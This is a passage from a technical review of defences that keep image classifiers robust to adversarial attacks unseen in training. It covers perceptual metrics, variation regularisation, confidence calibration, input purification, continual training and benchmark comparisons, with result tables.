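*Double Down on Defense* (2026) offers guarantees for perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints used to recognise near-copies of an image. Its method, DualShield, takes a hash that developers have already trained and calculates an ℓ2 radius within which no change to an image can stop it from matching. This helps to catch copies, but it doesn't provide a distance for training classifiers.

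### Robust image models as distances

The most robust metrics in recent tests come from larger models first trained against attacks. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started with CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. They fine-tuned its image network on ImageNet against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, then measured the distance between two images by the angle between the network's outputs.

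They tested several metrics on NIGHTS and on BAPPS, the dataset behind LPIPS and R-LPIPS, each time attacking the reference image.

| Metric | NIGHTS: clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | BAPPS: clean | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
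| Robust CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

*Agreement with people in percent, from Croce and colleagues. The attack radii are 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ2.*

Adversarial training raised CLIP's agreement with people on NIGHTS from 87.2% to 92.3%, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry little meaning for people. The model's robustness also extended to ℓ2 attacks, which it was not trained on.

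BAPPS is probably the more relevant test for PAT because it compares small patches with distortions such as blur, while NIGHTS compares whole pictures that differ in things like pose or the number of objects. On BAPPS, even the fine-tuned model fell to 29.2% under ℓ∞ attacks, well below chance. A metric can therefore be robust when it compares the content of two pictures but easy to attack when it compares the fine detail that determines whether a change is visible.

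Croce and colleagues also give some evidence on images that look different but get a small distance, an error LipSim's guarantee doesn't cover. They altered a plain grey image until the model's output for it matched the output for a photograph. The result was only noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable reconstruction of the photograph's content with the robust version. These are only a few reconstructions, so they don't show how often the robust version still makes this error.

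### Does a repaired distance produce better classifiers?

Ghildyal and Liu expect more accurate and robust metrics to lead to stronger defences. One could test this directly by replacing LPIPS in PAT with a repaired metric and retraining the classifier. The R-LPIPS paper proposes this experiment but leaves it to future work. Kettunen and colleagues used E-LPIPS to train networks that restore damaged images, with slightly better results than with LPIPS, but that task doesn't involve adversarial attacks.

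Croce and colleagues used robust CLIP to filter images by matching each one to the most similar labelled example. Robust CLIP recognised 92.2% of sexually explicit images, and 75.0% after an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. DreamSim's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 5.4%. This shows that a robust metric is useful when an attacker targets the metric. But it might not improve a PAT classifier much if Fast-LPA still misses the worst images in the training set.

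Such an experiment would also need a new human study to choose the bound, since an LPIPS value of 0.5 has no fixed equivalent in another metric. In *SCOOTER*, Olatunji and Kudenko (2025) give guidelines for such studies, including how many people to recruit and how similar their ratings must be before an attack counts as imperceptible. They argue that earlier human tests of attacks without norm limits were too weak to give statistically significant results.

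### What a perfect distance would miss

A distance bound that admits only imperceptible changes excludes visible changes that keep the correct label, such as stickers, thick fog and falling snow, even if the distance matches human sight exactly.

Raising the bound doesn't solve this, because a single distance can't measure both how different two images look and whether they show the same thing. Adding one short stroke can turn a handwritten 6 into an 8, and people would probably call that a smaller change than covering the page in fog. Any bound loose enough to include the fog would then also include the stroke, and training would teach the model to label the 8 as a 6.

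Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of rose hips. The picture still shows rose hips after noise, motion blur or a saturation change has moved some pixel values by 240 out of 255. Another change of the same ℓ∞ size turns the rose hips into a different object.

Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on random corruptions are consistent with this limit. They measured how much accuracy each model lost to corruption, divided by AlexNet's loss. On ImageNet-100, PAT reduced the figure for blur from 0.57 with ordinary training to about 0.36, but the figure for weather effects rose slightly, from 0.56 to about 0.6. On CIFAR-10, PAT reduced the figure for blur from 1.57 to about 0.3, but the figure for weather fell only from 1.03 to about 0.9.

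## Can robustness be made to spread beyond the set a model was trained on?

Union training and perceptual training are both ways to choose a better perturbation set. A developer can instead keep the set and change what the model learns from it, so that its predictions also stay stable for some distance outside the set. This works with any set, so developers can combine it with either strategy.

### Two parts of one gap

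In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai and colleagues call the threat model used in training the source, S, and the attacker's threat model at test time the target, T. They assume that T allows everything S allows and more. Training lowers L̂_S, the average worst-case loss over S on the training images. The developer wants a low L_T, the expected worst-case loss over T on new images. If L_S is the worst-case loss over S on new images, the difference splits into two parts:

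L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

The first bracket is the threat-model gap, the extra loss on the same images when the attacker has more options. The second is the sample gap, the extra loss from ordinary overfitting when the same attacks are applied to new images. Suppose the worst-case loss over S is 0.5 on training images and 0.9 on new ones, and the worst-case loss over T is 2.4 on the new images. The total gap of 1.9 is then a threat-model gap of 1.5 plus a sample gap of 0.4.

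Earlier theory had dealt with the sample gap. To limit the threat-model gap, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. They then define the variation of h over a threat model N:

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here N(x) is the perturbation set of the image x. Variation measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same image. It doesn't involve the correct label. The bound is

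L_T − L_S ≤ ρ σ V(h, T)

where σ is the most that g's output can change per unit of change in the features, and ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the output.

The proof compares the most damaging image in T(x) with the most damaging one in S(x). Both lie in T(x), because T contains S, so the distance between their features is at most the maximum in the definition of variation. Their outputs differ by at most σ times that distance, and their losses by at most ρσ times it. In most of the experiments, h is the whole network and its features are the raw class scores, or logits, so σ is 1. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, ρ is √2. If the variation over T were 2, the attacker's extra options would then add at most about 2.8 to the loss.

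### From source variation to target variation

A developer who doesn't know T can't lower V(h, T) directly, but can lower V(h, S). An expansion function s links the two. It must satisfy V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that training might produce, and it must be increasing and continuous at zero, with s(0) = 0. If such a function exists, the threat-model gap is at most ρσ s(V(h, S)), so lowering V(h, S) lowers this bound even if T and s are unknown.

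For a linear feature extractor, h(x) = Wx, the variation on a large ℓ2 ball is proportional to the variation on a small one. Suppose the largest singular value of W is 3, so W stretches a change to the image by a factor of at most 3. Opposite points of a ball of radius 0.5 are 1 apart, so the variation is 3. In a ball of radius 1, they are 2 apart, so the variation is 6. The expansion function is therefore s(v) = 2v, and training that halves the variation on the small ball to 1.5 also halves it on the large one, to 3.

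The same reasoning works between norms. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, so a linear extractor's variation over the ℓ∞ ball is at most about 3.5 times its variation over the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists from any ℓp ball to its union with a ball in another norm, provided the ratio of W's largest to smallest singular value is bounded.

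No expansion function exists if S contains only the unaltered image, as in ordinary training, because the source variation is then zero for every feature extractor while the target variation can be large.

A deep network can come close to this case even when S is a full-sized ball, because it can be flat inside the ball and steep just outside. Tramèr and Boneh found threshold filters in MNIST networks that remove any change of up to 0.3 to a black pixel but let larger changes through. A linear extractor can't do this, because doubling a change always doubles its effect.

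Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation on 315 saved versions of adversarially trained ResNet-18s and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The slope depended on the pair of attacks. It was 1.3 from ℓ∞ to StAdv but 28.6 from StAdv to ℓ∞, which fits the poor protection that StAdv training gives against norm attacks. These lines describe only the networks that training produced, so they don't rule out a network that is flat inside the set and steep outside it.

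The resulting limits are also loose. For one ℓ∞-trained network, the limit on the loss at twice the training radius was 12.85, while the measured loss was 2.44. In another test, with training at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and evaluation at radius 1, the measured loss of 1.51 exceeded the calculated limit of 1.16. PGD probably underestimated the variation in that test, since it can miss the two altered images whose features are farthest apart.

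### Variation regularisation

The theory suggests adding the source variation to the training objective as a penalty:

min over f of (1/n) Σ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of L(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For the second, PGD starts from two random points in the perturbation set and moves them so that their features get farther apart. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. If both terms use equally long attacks, training can take three times as long.

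| Data and source | λ | Clean | Source | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 0 | 60.9 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 16.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
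| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 0.75 | 51.5 | 38.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 0 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 1 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 9.5 | 80.4 | 18.0 | 6.8 |

*Accuracy in percent for ResNet-18, from Dai and colleagues. The source radius is 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Each target also includes the source attack, and the union also includes ReColorAdv. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.*

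On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy under StAdv rises from 0.8% to 34.4%, although it never trained on a warped image. Accuracy under the source attack stays about the same. But the gains are uneven, and the ℓ∞-trained network doesn't improve against the larger ℓ2 attack.

The main drawback is that clean accuracy falls, by three points for the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network and by ten for the ℓ∞-trained one. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, loses 13 points with an ℓ∞ source. Dai and colleagues suspect that the penalty smooths the boundaries between classes so much that the network can no longer fit some images.

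The regulariser also doesn't replace knowledge of the attacks. When Dai and colleagues used MAX to train the same architecture directly on the CIFAR-10 target attacks, it withstood all of them on 27.2% of images, compared with 11.3% for the regularised ℓ2-trained network.

### The regulariser with perceptual training

Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training (PAT), using AlexNet to measure LPIPS distance.

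| Test | Bound 0.5, λ = 0 | Bound 0.5, λ = 0.1 | Bound 1, λ = 0 | Bound 1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.6 | 85.1 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 38.8 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 29.4 |
| ℓ2 | 44.3 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 35.1 |
| StAdv | 5.8 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 |
| ReColorAdv | 60.8 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Union of these four attacks | 2.1 | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| PPGD | 16.2 | 48.7 | 26.6 | 56.9 |
| LPA | 2.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 30.8 |

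*Accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, from Dai and colleagues. The attack sizes match those in the earlier PAT tables.*

The paper reports an improvement over PAT of 21 percentage points on LPIPS-based attacks, with accuracy under LPA rising from 9.8% to 30.8% for models trained with a bound of 1. The test allows LPIPS distances of only up to 0.5, so LPA is a foreseen attack by the paper's own definition. The gain shows that the penalty helps the model learn the perturbation set it was already training on, which plain PAT does badly, but it isn't evidence that robustness spreads beyond that set. On the union of the other four attacks, the same model gains only one point.

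Gradient masking could also account for part of the 21 points, because PPGD and LPA both rely on gradients. Dai and colleagues tested the norm-trained models with the full AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, and found no sign of masking, but AutoAttack has no version for LPIPS bounds.

The smaller bound gives a more useful result. With λ = 0.1, union accuracy rises from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, to 85.1%. PAT with a bound of 1 reaches a similar union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 15 points. However, setting λ = 0.1 also lowers accuracy by about seven points under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Union accuracy was still 3.7% at λ = 0.05, and repeated runs would show how reliable such an abrupt improvement is.

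### Random perturbations in place of attacks

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, train without using any attacks. Manifold regularisation assumes that natural images fill only a thin, curved part of the space of all possible images, and it penalises a model whose output changes quickly along that part. The usual method compares each image with its neighbours. CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for that to be informative, so Jin and Rinard compare each image with slightly altered copies of itself.

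For every image x, a random change r moves each value up or down by the full radius ε, and the network runs on both x + r and x − r. The first penalty is the squared distance between the two outputs. The second compares which units are active for each input. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the pattern of active and inactive units determines which linear function the network applies. The penalty grows when the two inputs produce different patterns, which encourages the network to be a single linear function near each image. Linearity is relevant because the expansion function is certain to exist only for linear extractors.

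Training took three hours on one GPU, since it needs only two extra passes through the network per image. The resulting ResNet-18 had 36.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and 57.5% under ℓ2 attacks of 0.5, both measured with AutoAttack. It also had 66.0% accuracy under Wasserstein attacks, compared with 76% for a network trained against those attacks. Both penalties were necessary, since accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD was 40.5% with both, 24.9% with only the activation penalty, and 20.1% with only the output penalty.

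Jin and Rinard compare their ℓ2 result with a figure of under 5% for ordinary ℓ∞ training, but Croce and Hein later measured 59.7% for an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 at the same ℓ2 radius. That network's clean accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 70.0% for Jin and Rinard's. Jin and Rinard's method therefore saves a great deal of computation but does not give broader robustness between these two norms.

Random perturbations can also supplement adversarial training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) compared several penalties on 12 types of attack, including snow, Gabor noise and elastic warps. Its noise penalty measures how far the logits move when uniform random noise is added to the image.

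| Source | Penalty | Clean | Source | Mean of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.1 | 70.0 | 44.3 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | Variation | 90.0 | 70.4 | 48.9 | 5.4 |
| ℓ2 | Uniform noise | 88.3 | 66.7 | 49.2 | 6.2 |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.5 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| ℓ∞ | Variation | 82.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 5.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Uniform noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

*Accuracy in percent for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, from Dai and colleagues.*

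Uniform noise raises the average slightly more than the variation penalty does, but it lowers accuracy under the source attack, by ten points for ℓ∞. The variation penalty preserves accuracy under the source attack. With either penalty, an attacker who can choose among all 12 attacks still succeeds on more than 90% of images.

### Refusing to answer

A model that can't classify an unfamiliar image correctly might still flag it by assigning low confidence to its prediction. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that ordinary adversarial training fails on unseen attacks because it trains the network to be highly confident throughout the perturbation ball, a pattern the network can't meaningfully extend outside it. They instead train the network to lower its confidence as an image moves away from the original, hoping that confidence stays low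 farther out.

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels. For the other half, an ℓ∞ attack looks for the altered image on which the network is most confident in a wrong class. The label for that image is a mixture, with weight w on the correct class and 1 − w spread evenly over all classes:

w = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))¹⁰

For a change of a tenth of the radius, w is about 0.35, so with ten classes the network should give the correct class a probability of about 41%. For a change of half the radius, w is about 0.001, and the network should give all ten classes nearly equal probability.

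At test time, the system rejects any image for which the network's highest class probability falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean images the network classifies correctly. They measured errors among the images an attacker can get past the threshold, and applied the same kind of rejection to the other models.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 24 | Border |
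|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ℓ∞ training | 18.3 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 79.6 |
| MSD on three norms | 17.6 | 53.2 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 68.6 | 82.6 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 66.1 |

*Error in percent on CIFAR-10 after rejection, from Stutz and colleagues; lower is better. In the last column, the attacker may repaint a three-pixel border. The ℓ∞ radius in training was 0.03.*

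The calibrated network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, yet it makes fewer errors under large ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and far fewer on clean images, than a network trained on all three norms at smaller radii. But it does worse than both other models on the ℓ∞ attack used in training, and when that attack doubles in size, the network's error rate reaches 92.4%. The low confidence it learned inside the training ball evidently doesn't always continue outside it.

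These error rates may be too low, because the network is hard to attack. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the best single attack run fooled the network on 23.6% of images, but 39.1% were misclassified in at least one of 84 runs. For a conventionally trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Since the other runs found so many errors that the best one missed, a better attack might find more.

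Allowing rejection also changes what counts as success, because the system may refuse to classify an imperceptibly changed image even though the correct answer is obvious to a person. This is acceptable if a person can check the rejected images, but less useful if the attacker only wants to stop the system from working, since any change that triggers a rejection achieves that goal.

### Cleaning the input

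Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to remove the attacker's changes before the image is classified. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses models trained to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Faint adversarial noise makes such a model attend to the wrong patches, and its reconstruction gets noticeably worse. The method treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of tampering. It runs PGD in reverse, making small changes to the image that lower the reconstruction error, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

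The basic version doesn't train on any attack, so every norm is unseen. With MaskDiT, a reconstruction model that is also a diffusion-based image generator, it reached 92.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 50.6% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 and 64.5% under ℓ2 attacks of size 1. Fine-tuning the purifier with a classification loss raised these figures to 93.1%, 62.1% and 73.6%. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned version reached 29.9% under ℓ∞ attacks and 43.3% under ℓ2 attacks.

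Purification's measured robustness depends heavily on the test attack, because its many steps and frequent randomness make useful gradients hard to obtain. Dou and colleagues therefore took these measurements with 200 steps of PGD, averaging each gradient over 20 runs of the purifier. The fine-tuned version scored 62.1% on ℓ∞ under this attack and 75.8% under AutoAttack, the weaker test here. They use the higher figure to claim a clear lead over adversarial training, whose best comparison model reached 63.4%. Under the PGD attack, purification is about level with that model, although it keeps slightly higher clean accuracy and needs no additional training images.

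The main drawback is that the method is slow at test time. Purifying and classifying a batch of 32 images with the fine-tuned MaskDiT version took about 30 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 63 seconds for ImageNet. The purifier can also change each pixel value only slightly. This limit suits faint noise but is probably a poorer match for StAdv, which can change a few values near an edge by a large amount.

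### Updating the model when a new attack appears

All these defences have to work on the day of the attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider this an unrealistic goal, because researchers keep inventing attacks and no existing defence withstands all the known ones. They propose judging a defence also by how quickly it recovers, a property they call adversarial resilience. A resilient defence

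- keeps its error on known attacks below a strict limit,
- keeps its error on a new attack below a looser limit,
- brings the new attack within the strict limit after a short, fixed time, and
- stays accurate on clean images throughout.

In the hardest version of the problem, the defender sees only the altered images that arrive at test time, without their originals or correct labels. An attacker could then send images designed to corrupt the model's update. In the easier version, called continual adaptive robustness, the defender learns how the attack works, for instance from a published paper, and can run it on the original training images.

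Dai and colleagues (2025) address the easier version of the problem. They train a model on one attack and fine-tune it for ten epochs whenever another appears. To limit how much robustness to earlier attacks the model loses, they add a penalty, similar to variation, on how far an attack can move the logits from their values on the clean image. They prove that a model's losses under any two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the two attacks' logit distances, plus a sampling error. This holds even if neither perturbation set contains the other. But training on one attack directly lowers only that attack's distance, so the bound doesn't guarantee robustness to a new one.

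In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ2 attacks encounters StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColorAdv attacks, in that order. The table gives results when each update uses only the newest attack.

| Latest attack | Penalty | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | No | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| StAdv | No | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| ℓ∞ | No | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
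| ReColorAdv | No | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| ℓ2 | Yes | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| StAdv | Yes | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 | 21.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Yes | 69.2 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 | 36.6 |
| ReColorAdv | Yes | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 |

*Accuracy in percent for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 after each update, from Dai and colleagues. The ℓ2 radius is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ radius 8/255.*

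Without the penalty, the model learns to resist StAdv and loses nearly all of that robustness within two updates. The penalty slows this loss, but StAdv accuracy still falls from 61.5% to 25.8%. After training only on ℓ2 attacks, the model with the penalty already withstands all four attacks on 31.3% of images, more than after the last update.

Forgetting is less of a problem if each update also trains on the older attacks. When Dai and colleagues sampled from all the known attacks with Croce and Hein's E-AT, final union accuracy was 29.4% without the penalty and 34.9% with it. Training a new model on all four attacks with MAX gave 37.4% but took 61 hours. The whole sequence of regularised training and updates took 27 hours, with about three hours for each update. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch also gave better results than updating.

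Continual training therefore gives up some robustness in exchange for speed. It also leaves the model exposed to a new attack until the defender learns of it and finishes the update, so an attacker who keeps a method secret can go on using it.

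## Which strategy does better on attacks outside its training set?

Neither strategy is clearly better overall. In the largest benchmark, a union-trained model has the best average score, while perceptual adversarial training (PAT) does best when each model is scored only on the attack that hurts it most. Both results depend heavily on the choice of test attacks. Hardly any experiments compare the two strategies with the same network, the same training images and an attack that is new to both.

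### A direct comparison on four attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the closest comparison, on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-50s for all their union-trained and PAT models. They trained the union models on all four test attacks and the PAT models on none of them. Their table also includes manifold regularisation, Jin and Rinard's method of training without any attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
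|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four attacks, AVG | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
| All four attacks, MAX | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 21.2 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Laidlaw and colleagues.*

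Self-bounded PAT beats MAX by four to seven points on each attack, but its union accuracy is only half a point higher because MAX's errors under different attacks fall on the same images more often. MAX's union accuracy is 4.3 points below its accuracy under ℓ∞, the attack it resists least, while the gap for self-bounded PAT is 8.3 points. A half-point difference in union accuracy is too small to rank the two models, since the ResNet-18s that Jiang and Singh list vary by about that much between training runs. The AlexNet-bounded model leads MAX more clearly, by 6.4 points of union accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 12.4 points lower.

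PAT's result is still impressive, because MAX trained on the test attacks and took four times as long. But it doesn't show that PAT beats union training in general, since this MAX model may not have been strong. Training MAX on larger changes than the test uses might help, as it did for the models that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on StAdv or ReColorAdv alone.

None of the attacks in this experiment is new to both strategies. MAX trained on the four in the table. The other two test attacks are PPGD and LPA, and PAT trained on a version of LPA. Union-trained models do badly against these two, but MAX did not train on them, just as PAT did not train on the four in the table.

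On ImageNet-100, where MAX required too much compute to run, self-bounded PAT withstood all five test attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 0.9% for random-choice training. Random choice also failed on CIFAR-10, where MAX did far better, so the ImageNet-100 result shows only that PAT beats the form of union training that uses the least compute. PAT also did much better than the model trained on ℓ2 alone, a stronger baseline at 12.3%.

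### MultiRobustBench

For *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, covering nine types at 20 strengths each. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic warps, two JPEG attacks and an LPIPS attack, which succeeds on an image if either PPGD or LPA does.

Raw accuracy would make a model look weak wherever an attack is hard for everyone. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on that same attack at that same strength. They call the result the competitiveness ratio. If a model is 45% accurate under an attack and the specialist is 60% accurate, the ratio is 75. There are two overall scores:

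average score = 100 × mean over attacks P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

worst-case score = 100 × minimum over attacks P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

Here acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc*(P) is the specialist's accuracy under the same attack. Both scores also include unaltered images as a 181st "attack".

| Ranking | Training | Clean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Union of three norms, extra data | 88.9 | 67.76 |
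| Average, 2nd | ℓ2 only, extra data | 91.8 | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | Union of three norms | 81.5 | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | PAT with variation regularisation | 72.5 | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | PAT | 71.6 | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 2.47 |

*Leading models on CIFAR-10, from Dai and colleagues. Both union-trained models use Madaan and colleagues' method, which picks a norm at random.*

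The three models with the best worst-case results rank fourth to sixth by average ratio. The order can reverse if, for example, one model has a ratio of 80 on nine tenths of the attacks and 0 on the rest, while another has 60 on nine tenths and 5 on the rest. The first then has the higher average, 72 against 54.5, but the lower worst case, 0 against 5.

The choice of attacks also favours union training in the average. The three norms supply 60 of the 180 attacks and JPEG another 40, and ℓ2 training already transfers well to JPEG. Many of the attacks are weak; the ℓ∞ radii, for example, start at about 1/255. A model's accuracy under a very weak attack is close to its clean accuracy, so PAT's clean accuracy of 71.6% lowers its average.

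The worst-case scores are all very low. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time under any attack, which gives a ratio of at least 10. Every trained model falls below that on at least one attack, so an untrained network would rank first. Dai and colleagues found that the worst-case score of an ℓ∞-trained model started near the level of guessing and fell quickly during the first 50 epochs of training.

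The order of the three models with the best worst-case scores also means little. If the specialist were 60% accurate, the difference between 3.30 and 3.04 would be about 16 of the 10,000 test images. When Dai and colleagues instead divided each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest specialist accuracy, the same three models came out on top, but in reverse order.

### Which test attacks had each model already seen?

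The PAT models were trained with an LPIPS bound of 1, so their training set covers all 20 of the benchmark's LPIPS attacks, which go up to 0.5. The union-trained models were trained on 15 of the 180 attacks, all norm attacks at the smaller radii. This difference may explain part of PAT's worst-case lead, because an LPIPS attack could be the worst attack for a union-trained model. The worst attack for PAT is probably an elastic warp, which determined the lowest ratio in Dai and colleagues' further experiments with the method.

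Five of the nine attack types are new to both strategies: StAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic warps and the two JPEG attacks. StAdv and elastic warps are the hardest types for the 16 models overall. PAT has the best average ratio against StAdv, at 50.35. The best average ratio against elastic warps is only 38.48, achieved by a model that uses neither strategy and was trained on ℓ∞ attacks with extra data.

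Dai and colleagues also combined the two strategies by training on either an LPIPS attack or an elastic attack, whichever gave the higher loss. Scores throughout training were almost the same as with LPIPS alone, even against elastic warps, so training against a known weakness evidently doesn't always fix it.

Dai and colleagues' other measure, the stability constant, compares training attacks with other attacks of nearly the same difficulty. It is the largest ratio of the difference in the model's accuracy to the difference in difficulty, so lower is better. The constant is 5,823 for PAT and between 1,494 and 2,502 for the union-trained models. This gap is not strong evidence against PAT, because the ratio becomes enormous whenever two attacks happen to be almost equally difficult. A difference of 50 points in accuracy and 0.01 points in difficulty already gives 5,000. Dai and colleagues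 say that a fair comparison should include only models with the same training attacks. Among the PAT models, variation regularisation lowers the constant to 4,947.

### Extra data and model size

The two models with the best average scores were both trained with extra data. Extra data raised the union method's score by 4.2 points, while union training scored only 2.3 points higher than ℓ2 training when both used extra data. The sources of the extra images differ, so the comparison is rough, but extra data seems to matter at least as much as the choice between one norm and three.

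PAT benefits from extra data too. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PAT and a million synthetic images, which averaged 69.14, above the leader's 67.76. They present this as the best average so far, but they used weaker norm attacks than the leaderboard does and say the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The extra images helped against norm, JPEG and LPIPS attacks but considerably lowered the worst ratios for StAdv and ReColorAdv. For the union of three norms, extra data improved both the average and the worst-case score.

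Unexpectedly, Dai and colleagues found that smaller networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) generally scored higher than larger ones (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), whether trained on ℓ2, ℓ∞, LPIPS or the union of norms. They suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks seen in training. An ℓ∞-trained ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the smaller networks but a lower average score.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports the opposite. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks against ℓ∞ attacks on six small datasets, using two training losses and three schedules, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The tests covered clean images, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. With full fine-tuning, networks of 80 to 90 million parameters clearly outperformed smaller ones. The best was ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network with ordinary supervised pretraining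 on a large set of labelled photographs. Networks pretrained with adversarial attacks did best only when fine-tuning was short or changed just the final layer.

Pretraining is a plausible reason for the disagreement. Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, usually on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, while the pretrained networks had already been trained on a million images or more. The tests also differ. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes all five of its test conditions as unseen, but one is the ℓ∞ attack used in training and another is clean images. It includes no worst-case StAdv or elastic attacks, the kind against which models in MultiRobustBench are least robust.

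### ImageNet-UA

The attacks in ImageNet-UA are further from anything in either strategy's training set. Kang and colleagues introduced this benchmark in a later version of their work on unforeseen attacks. Its eight core attacks are

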